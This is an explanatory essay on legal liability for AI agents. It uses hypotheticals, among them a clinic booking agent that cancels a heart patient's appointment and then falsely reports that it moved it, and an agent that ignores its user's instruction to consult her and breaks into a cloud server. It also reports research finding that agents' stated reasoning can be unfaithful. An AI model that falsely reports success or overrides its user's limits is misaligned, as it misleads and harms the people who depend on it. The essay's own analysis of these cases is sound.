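The group could also point out that in both *Woodland* and *Hughes v Rattan* the claimant blamed a person for being careless. Here nobody was careless, and an agent can't be negligent. If the group had to pay anyway, it would be liable more often for its software's mistakes than for its receptionists', since it doesn't have to pay when a receptionist does everything properly and something still goes wrong. A court might avoid that difference by asking whether a competent receptionist would have made the same mistake, but that brings back the baseline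 problem, and the courts have not yet decided whether the group would be liable.

Non-delegable duties would do little for the victims of the break-in, because they protect people in an organisation's care, such as patients, pupils and employees, not strangers whose data is on a compromised server.

### Making the makers pay

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. This matters because the companies that make general-purpose models often won't be liable in negligence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that these companies won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain.

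The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the clinic group's agent went into service in November, the older rules would apply unless a later update changed it substantially. Britain, which has left the EU, still uses its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which may not cover software supplied online. Singapore's product liability laws don't cover losses from AI, and IMDA's working group advised against extending them without further study.

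Under the directive, the patient could claim against the system provider as the agent's maker, and against the developer if the model was a defective component. The clinic group wouldn't normally be liable. But it would count as the maker if it built the agent for its own use, and it could take on a maker's liability if it substantially modified an agent outside the provider's control.

The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since outsiders can rarely look inside an AI model, the directive helps claimants prove their case in several ways.

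| What the patient shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | Orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets |
| The company failed to disclose that evidence, the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Presumes that the agent was defective |
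| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Presumes that the defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

The company can try to disprove anything the court presumes. The patient might use the agent's message and the diary to argue that reporting a move that never happened was an obvious malfunction. The provider would probably reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from an agent advertised as 99% accurate. That argument might work for a misunderstood request, but it is less convincing for a false report, because ordinary software could have checked the diary before the agent sent its message.

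The directive also leaves a gap for unforeseeable failures. A company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict this defence. The defence wouldn't be much use against the heart patient's claim, because researchers had already documented agents falsely reporting success. But it could protect a company whose agent failed in a way that was new to science, and people harmed by such a failure also go uncompensated under negligence law.

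Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

The heart patient's injury therefore qualifies, but most of the losses from Alice's agent don't. The cloud company can't claim because it is a company. Its customers lost money and privacy, which aren't on the list, and a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt their data. They could claim only if the leak had caused a listed harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury.

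### Strict liability without a defect

A wider rule would make companies pay for harm their agents cause even if the victim can't identify a defect. One precedent is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had to pay, although he hadn't been careless himself, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Some members of IMDA's working group thought it was useful to compare an agent's unexpected behaviour to the escaping water, but others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous. The comparison seems to fit an agent that controls a whole computer better than one that can only edit a diary.

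In one version that the group discussed, a victim could claim the full amount from the developer, the system provider or the deployer. Whichever company paid could then recover shares from the others, perhaps according to how much control each had. The main advantage is that victims get paid without having to work out which company caused the failure. The companies would still argue over that among themselves, using the same technical evidence, and it could take years. The law could name one company to pay victims first, but members expected that choice to be difficult.

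Supporters added that clear rules would make people more willing to use agents and encourage companies to build better safeguards and limit what their agents do. Opponents worried that companies would face open-ended claims, because harm from an agent can spread unpredictably, and that some would stay out of the market.

The group considered limiting this liability by capping damages, applying it only to high-risk uses or consumer products, or covering only victims within a set number of "hops" from the agent. Under a one-hop limit, the cloud company would presumably receive compensation but its customers would not, although the customers could do even less to prevent the break-in.

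The opponents also objected that liability without fault could weaken incentives to be careful. Alice might use her agent less responsibly if somebody else always paid. Companies that had invested in testing might stop testing, because they would be treated the same as companies that hadn't. Some members replied that careful companies also know agents are unpredictable and choose to use them anyway.

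A simple example shows a better reply. Suppose the booking agent causes £50,000 of harm in an average year, and nightly diary checks costing £20,000 would reduce this to £10,000. Assume also that every patient with a valid claim brings one, and that a court would consider it negligent not to check.

| | What the clinic group pays under negligence | What it pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
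| With nightly checks | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Without them | £50,000 | £50,000 |

Checking saves the group money under either rule. Under strict liability, being careful does not help a company defend a claim, but careful companies face fewer claims.

The larger difference is whether the group uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it £25,000 a year in staff costs. Under negligence, the group checks the diary and comes out £5,000 ahead, while patients bear £10,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the group would also pay for that harm and lose £5,000, so it would go back to receptionists. That is the better outcome, because the agent's total cost, including the harm to patients, is more than it saves.

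But suppose being able to book at midnight is also worth £30,000 a year to patients. The agent is now well worth having, yet strict liability would still lead the group to drop it unless the group could charge patients for the convenience. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. He argues that it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people, and that general-purpose models bring many such benefits.

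### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course for companies that develop general-purpose models. They would still be liable only for negligence, but the malfunction itself could be enough evidence of carelessness to get a claimant to a jury if the model behaved much as a person committing a crime or deliberate wrong would, or if it clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance.

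Courts have long done something similar with ordinary accidents. In the Californian case *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong, but the court let the jury infer from the explosion that the bottler had been careless.

The break-in at the cloud company fits Ramakrishnan's first situation, because a person who did the same thing would probably be committing a crime. The heart patient would have to rely on the second situation. A jury might well think that patients can legitimately expect an agent not to report appointments that don't exist, but the developer would reply that everybody knows agents make mistakes.

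Ramakrishnan would also extend developers' duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That could help the cloud company and its customers, whom the EU directive mostly leaves out.

The best argument for inferring negligence is that the developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the inference would let a claimant with no inside information at least make the developer explain this to a jury. But an agent's malfunction is much weaker evidence of carelessness than an exploding bottle is. Bottles rarely explode if the bottler has been careful, whereas agents can go wrong even after everyone has taken reasonable care, as IMDA's group accepted.

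People who favour strict liability object that, under a negligence rule, a developer that convinces the jury it was careful wins and the victim bears the loss.

The proposal also fits the clinic group less well than the developer. If the agent loses an appointment, the cause could be the model, the provider's instructions or the diary software, so the loss alone doesn't suggest that the clinic group was the careless party.

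### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration wants to use liability to keep AI companies careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

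Taken literally, that describes strict liability, but existing law mostly requires fault. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc). *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the administration's approach to lead to conflicts over who pays.

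Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to Hawley's press release on Targeted News Service. It would amend the main American hacking law. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and it did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

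The bill therefore sets a stricter standard for developers than for the organisations using their agents. A developer can be liable for a risk it ought to have discovered, but an operator that never looked into the risk seems to avoid liability. The bill also keeps a fault requirement, so a developer whose safeguards were reasonable wouldn't be liable for the break-in. It wouldn't help the heart patient, because the booking agent had permission to use the diary.

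Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If the developer in Alice's case had done everything it reasonably could, it would be liable under Trahan's draft but not under Hawley and Murphy's bill.

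Neither proposal was close to becoming law in October. Trahan's was a discussion draft, not yet a formal bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Murphy had introduced theirs, but *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described it the same day as upcoming. The Roll Call article also noted that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

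Other proposals borrow from product liability and cover deployers in more detail. Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, developers could face strict liability claims, while deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent.

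A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would expose more companies to liability. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else substantially and unforeseeably alters the model. Deployers and distributors could also be jointly and severally liable, which normally means a victim can collect the full amount from any of them. The heart patient could then collect from a solvent clinic group without waiting for it and the developer to settle how much each should pay. The bill would also cancel business-to-business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others.

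### Who can find and reduce the risk

In *Escola*, Justice Roger Traynor agreed that the waitress should win, but wanted to hold the bottler strictly liable instead of inferring that it had been careless. He argued that responsibility should fall "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards to life and health". The bottler was clearly the right party to hold responsible for a bottle of Coca-Cola. The right party for an AI agent depends on who can discover the risk and who can reduce it, and these may be different companies.

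The argument for holding developers strictly liable is that one improvement to a model can protect every organisation that uses it. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for new precautions. Negligence law does this less well, because courts mostly ask whether a company took known precautions, and rarely whether it should have invented better ones. A clinic group can't do that research, however much it has to pay in damages.

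However, a developer may never learn that an appointment is missing, while the clinic group can find out from its diary and limit what the agent cancels. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the group would have less reason to check. The system provider may have the cheapest fix, since it could make the software refuse any cancellation until the patient has a new slot.

Ramakrishnan doubts that liability is enough on its own, whoever pays. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, although society depends heavily on them to do both. Strict liability doesn't remove this problem, because victims still have to show that the agent caused their injury, and a company may prefer not to keep records that would help prove it. He therefore wants government bodies or credible independent experts to check developers'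 work before anyone gets hurt.

The disagreement is partly about whether most harmful failures come from the model, which would be a strong argument for making developers pay, or from giving an agent the wrong job or too much access, which would be a strong argument for making deployers pay. Incident records are too incomplete to show which is more common, and the heart patient's appointment could have disappeared for either reason.

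## A negligence claim worked through from start to finish

The injured heart patient sues the clinic group for negligence. Suppose five of the agent's 600 urgent cancellations each month are wrongful, and one wrongful cancellation in fifty leads to a serious injury, costing $500,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. On these invented figures, a patient is seriously injured about once every ten months.

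### Duty

The patient should easily establish a duty of care, because healthcare providers owe one to their patients. Under American law, the system provider and the developer probably owe the patient one too. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract.

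### Breach and the Hand formula

The patient then has to show what a reasonable clinic group would have done differently. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two possible complaints: negligent selection, or choosing an agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision, or failing to monitor or control it. According to a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, courts will probably ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, rather than whether they should have built the system. The patient should therefore name a specific precaution, such as having a receptionist approve the cancellation, rather than argue that the clinic should never have bought an agent.

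The best-known test for whether someone should have taken a precaution comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a group of barges broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted their ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But the barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank with its cargo of flour.

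Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, considered whether the barge's owner was careless in leaving her unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

$$B<P\times L$$

Hand applied the formula without figures. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

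For the clinic group, the expected loss each month is:

$$5\times\frac{1}{50}\times\$500{,}000=\$50{,}000$$

Suppose a receptionist checks all 600 urgent cancellations at $4 each, a generous estimate for about three minutes' work. The checks cost $2,400 a month. If they catch 80% of the mistakes, they prevent $40,000 of expected loss, so the group should have made them.

English courts consider similar factors without the algebra. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a garage worker who had only one good eye, even if workers with two good eyes didn't need them, because an accident could blind him completely. Similarly, a clinic group has more reason to check the cancellation of a cardiology appointment than that of an eye test.

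### When the result changes

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Monthly cost of the check | Expected loss it prevents | Should the group check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Receptionists catch only 13.6% of mistakes | $2,400 | $6,800 | Yes |
| One wrongful cancellation in 1,000 causes an injury | $2,400 | $2,000 | No |
| The agent wrongly cancels one urgent appointment every four months | $2,400 | $2,000 | No |
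| A nightly list already catches 95% of mistakes in time | $2,400 | $2,000 | No |
| Receptionists check all 20,000 requests | $80,000 | $40,000 | No |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts. Even reviewers that inattentive would be worth paying for here, unless the expected loss fell below $3,000 a month. The group should therefore still check urgent cancellations even if its estimate of the loss is sixteen times too high.

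The group has to make this estimate before the accident, and a good safety record can mislead it. With five wrongful cancellations a month, the group has a 55% chance of going six months without a serious injury. Counting wrongful cancellations would give it a better estimate than waiting for an injury.

### Objections to the formula

One practical objection is that nobody knows the figures. Hand himself warned in a 1949 case that they are hard to estimate, according to *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a law school handout. The handout also cites an argument that insurers have the best information about them, but insurers have little experience yet with claims involving AI agents. Uncertainty matters less when one side of the comparison is much larger than the other, as it is for urgent cancellations. It would matter much more if the check cost $30,000.

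Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects that courts rarely mention the formula and almost never decide cases by it. Wright counts eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the formula and none where he applied it. Two later judges who favoured it, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, never managed to settle a negligence question with it either. Wright thinks courts look instead at people's rights and relationships. The heart patient should therefore present the calculation as one argument among several, because the relationship of trust between clinic and patient may persuade a jury more.

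Other critics object to putting a price on life, or to counting only totals. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, recounts Ford's argument that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto cars would have cost $137 million in total and prevented only $49.5 million of harm. The jury still found Ford negligent. The article proposes comparing individuals before totals, starting with the person who would bear the largest cost of the precaution and the person who faces the largest expected loss. For the Pinto, that means comparing a buyer who would have paid $11 more with one who risked dying in a fire.

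This could matter if the clinic group had to check all 20,000 requests or none. Comparing totals would then count against checking, but comparing individuals would favour it, because each check costs $4 while a heart patient faces an expected loss of about $83 per urgent cancellation. Since the group can limit its checks to urgent cancellations, both methods lead to the same answer.

Even with the receptionist's check, patients bear an expected loss of $10,000 a month. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that leaving such losses with victims encourages too much risky activity.

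### Three clinics

Suppose three clinic groups use the same agent, and each loses a heart patient's appointment in the same way.

One clinic group relied on the supplier's sales claim of 99% accuracy and did no tests of its own. It would probably lose. It would cite *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which the House of Lords held that an employer wasn't negligent when a tool from a reputable manufacturer splintered and injured a worker. (Parliament later changed the result for employees.) But the defect in that tool was hidden, whereas the group could have found its agent's mistakes by comparing reports with the diary. The sales claim doesn't help much either, because an agent that is wrong 1% of the time mishandles six of the 600 urgent cancellations a month, which is more than enough to justify a $2,400 check.

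Another group ran 300 past requests, chosen at random, through a copy of its diary. The agent passed them all, and the group then let it cancel any appointment without approval. The group took some care and honestly believed that the agent worked, but 300 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and only about nine would have involved an urgent cancellation. A random sample of that size would miss this fault about 93% of the time. If the group had instead run 300 tests on urgent cancellations, it would have had about a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming the tests were independent and reproduced the conditions that caused the fault.

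This group has a better defence than the one that did no tests, but it would probably still lose. Its main mistake was giving the agent more authority than the tests justified. It could have let the agent handle routine appointments and kept the urgent ones for receptionists.

The last group found the fault in shadow running. It told the supplier, required a receptionist's approval for urgent cancellations, and kept records of all this. It also planted mistakes among the approval requests, and receptionists caught 80% of them, but they approved the heart patient's cancellation by mistake.

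The patient can easily prove that this group knew about the fault, but negligence depends on whether its response was reasonable. Its check prevented most of the harm at a sensible cost, so the patient would have to identify another precaution worth taking, and there may be one. With $10,000 of monthly loss remaining, a further $2,400 precaution would be worthwhile if it caught at least 24% of the remaining mistakes. A second receptionist might not catch that many if both receptionists tend to miss the same things, but software that blocks a cancellation until the diary shows a replacement could catch nearly all of them. If the group had asked the supplier for this software and was still waiting, it should have a letter showing that it asked.

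The group could also be vicariously liable if its receptionist was careless. It would be hard to defend a receptionist who approved the cancellation despite a large red "no replacement" warning. The negligence claim would probably fail unless the patient can prove that kind of carelessness or identify a cheap precaution the group ignored. The patient might then rely on a non-delegable duty, which doesn't require the group itself to have been careless.

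### Whether testing rewards ignorance

The group that did shadow running has a file proving it knew its agent lost urgent appointments. The group that did no tests has no such file, so a manager might conclude that it is safer not to test.

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) found this incentive in American claims about chemicals. Victims had to produce scientific research linking a product to their illness, and the manufacturer was usually best placed to do that research. Manufacturers could generally avoid liability by doing no research, and any danger they discovered could be used as evidence against them. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce.

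Constructive knowledge is the main answer to this worry, because an organisation that should have tested its agent can't use its ignorance as a defence. By not testing, it also loses the chance to fix the fault. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), the economist Steven Shavell made the related point in 1992 that whether negligence law encourages the right amount of investigation depends on the details of the rule. In some versions he studied, courts consider whether the defendant informed itself as well as how careful it was.

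The chemical cases also differ from the heart patient's because cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes, whereas a missing appointment can be seen in the diary the same day. Wagner accepts that the problem may not arise when harm appears immediately and is easier to trace.

The worry still holds in several situations:

- **Harm that nobody connects with the agent.** If the agent gives patients slightly wrong instructions about when to stop taking a medicine, some may become ill without suspecting why. A group that never checks may never face a claim.
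- **Faults that only unusually thorough testing would find.** Constructive knowledge doesn't extend to these.
- **Punitive damages.** American courts can award these to punish a defendant that consciously disregarded a danger. Constructive knowledge usually isn't enough, so a group that finds a fault and ignores it risks more than one that never looked.
- **Insurance.** Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that liability insurance can make ignorance cheaper, because the insurer bears the risk that the activity turns out to be dangerous.

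Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, wants tort law to go further and require companies to investigate widespread harm they have deliberately avoided learning about. Under existing law, the clinic group's safest course is to test and act on the results. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, so companies should document their risk controls. Records showing that the group knew of a fault and did not respond would be especially damaging evidence against it.

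### Proving what caused the injury

To prove causation, the patient has to show that a reasonable precaution would probably have saved the appointment, and that the appointment would probably have prevented the injury.

At the first step, "probably" means more likely than not. A receptionist who catches 80% of mistakes would probably have caught this one, but one who catches 13.6% probably wouldn't have. In the second case, the group would still have been careless not to employ the receptionist, since even that check is worth its cost, but the patient couldn't prove that it would have made a difference. The patient should therefore base the claim on a precaution that nearly always works, such as software that blocks a cancellation unless there is a replacement.

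The second step needs medical evidence. In the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him only a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability, and the House of Lords refused to compensate him for losing that chance. If a cardiologist thought the follow-up had a 40% chance of preventing the heart attack, an English patient would probably lose. Some American states do award damages for a lost chance in medical cases.

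Logs are the best way to establish what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build systems to record inputs, each use of a tool, outputs, outcomes and the agent's stated reasoning. Deployers should protect these records from tampering. In the heart patient's case, different log entries would point to different causes.

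| What the log contains | Likely cause | Who may have been at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A cancellation but no attempt to book | A mistake by the model, or unclear standing instructions | Developer or system provider |
| A rejected booking, then a message reporting success | The model ignored the error, and no software checked its message | Developer or system provider |
| A confirmed booking that is missing from the diary | A fault in the diary software | Tool supplier |
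| A receptionist's approval with no replacement slot | Poor review or a confusing screen | Clinic group or system provider |

An ordinary log may not be enough, because *Auditable Agents* (2026) finds that common tools for monitoring software don't establish who was responsible for an action or whether anyone has altered the record. If logs are missing, investigators have to rely on outside evidence, such as the patient's text messages. A program that checks each action before it takes effect can create tamper-evident records with a delay of less than ten milliseconds, so a group could hardly argue that the records would slow its agent down.

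A court can hold a false account against whoever gives it. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's attendant made up a story about his absence, and the Second Circuit treated this as evidence that he had no excuse. A court could draw a similar inference if a clinic group edited its logs after the heart attack.

### The agent's explanation

The patient's lawyers could also ask the agent why it cancelled the appointment, or read the reasoning it produced at the time. In the IMDA working group's hypothetical case about Alice, the agent's reasoning mentioned her instruction to consult her before any high-impact action, but the agent went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. If that reasoning is accurate, a more careful instruction from Alice wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because the agent would have ignored that too. But IMDA warns that such reasoning is generated text and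 may not record how the model reached its decision.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that models' explanations of their own decisions are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and can be coherent but misleading. In one experiment in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans aren't warming the climate. It gave almost the same answer as it had without that premise, so the reasoning in between can't have determined the answer. But this is only one example, about general knowledge, and an agent moving an appointment may depend more on its intermediate steps.

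*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. But explanations that help across many cases could still be wrong about the one cancelled appointment before the court, so they are better used as leads for investigators.

Suppose the agent's explanation is that it treated the new booking as accepted. Investigators could then test this by restoring a copy of the diary and running the patient's request 50 times with the booking accepted and 50 times with it rejected. If the agent falsely reports success in 40 of the runs with a rejected booking and in none of the others, the rejection probably triggered the false report. The test requires the same version of the agent, so as soon as the group learns of the injury, it should ask the provider to preserve that version.

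### Remoteness and defences

The clinic group is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the harm was too remote. Physical injury is a foreseeable result of delayed heart care, and it normally doesn't matter that the agent failed in an unusual way. It also doesn't help the group if the patient was unusually frail. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip and triggered a cancer he was already prone to. His employer had to pay for his death because the burn was foreseeable, even though the cancer wasn't.

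The group has a better chance of reducing the damages by arguing that the patient was also careless. IMDA's working group suggested judging people like Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Such a patient could reasonably believe a message saying the appointment had moved. But if the clinic had also sent two texts asking the patient to ring because no cardiology appointment was booked, a court might reduce a $500,000 award by 20%, to $400,000. In a few American states, any carelessness by the patient that contributed to the injury could defeat the claim.

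### Sharing the loss with suppliers

If the system provider and the developer were also careless, the clinic group may not have to bear the whole loss. Suppose a court finds the group responsible for 50% of the $500,000 ($250,000), the provider for 40% ($200,000) and the developer for 10% ($50,000). In England the patient can normally collect the full amount from the clinic group, which then has to recover the other shares from the provider and the developer. Some American states limit each defendant's liability to its own share. If the provider went bankrupt, its $200,000 would fall on the clinic group in England and on the patient in those states.

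These shares apply only to harm that each party helped to cause. In *Carroll Towing*, the attendant couldn't have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored him. The barge's owner could therefore recover all of the collision damage from the tug's owner and the company that had chartered it. But an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help, so the barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

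A similar division could arise at the clinic. Suppose the cancelled appointment was for that afternoon, and the patient had a mild heart attack the same night and a severe one a week later. The group's only fault was not having a nightly list of lost appointments, and the provider's was letting the agent cancel appointments without a replacement. Staff would have read the list the next morning, too late to prevent the mild attack. If the mild attack cost $100,000 and the severe one $400,000, the provider alone would be responsible for the $100,000. If the two companies split the other $400,000 equally, the provider would pay $300,000 and the group $200,000.

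In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose mapping how each company's choices and the AI system's actions led to the harm, so that courts can divide responsibility more systematically. They would also treat the system's safety features as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. The method seems useful, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody recorded. The contract can also change who finally pays, for example by capping what the provider owes the group.

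### Which evidence matters most

The ranking below is for the heart patient's claim. Another claim might need a different order.

| Rank | Evidence | What it would help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The diary and protected logs of the patient's request | What the agent did, and which precautions could have stopped it | Doesn't establish what the group should have known beforehand |
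| 2 | The group's live records, complaints and shadow running | What the group knew, and how often this agent failed | Reviewers may have missed mistakes |
| 3 | The group's own tests before launch | How careful the group was, and which faults it could have found | May include few urgent cancellations |
| 4 | A specific warning from the supplier or developer | That the group had notice of this kind of failure | Applies only from the date the group could have read it |
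| 5 | Published experiments and incidents | That this kind of failure was foreseeable | Can't give this agent's failure rate |
| 6 | Surveys, certificates and general guidance | What other organisations do or recommend | Custom isn't conclusive, and a certificate may cover a different version |
| 7 | The agent's explanation and the supplier's sales claims | Possible leads and what the group was told | Neither reliably establishes what happened or how often |

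The group's 300 clean tests and a diary showing five lost appointments a month can both be accurate, because the tests would usually miss a fault that rare. If the agent's explanation contradicts a protected log, the court should prefer the log. If published experiments suggest that people miss most mistakes but the group's receptionists caught 80% of planted ones, the group's own figure is better evidence, provided the planted mistakes resembled real ones.

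Proof that receptionists miss most mistakes supports one patient's complaint that the group relied on receptionists' approval, but undermines another patient's complaint that the group didn't require that approval.
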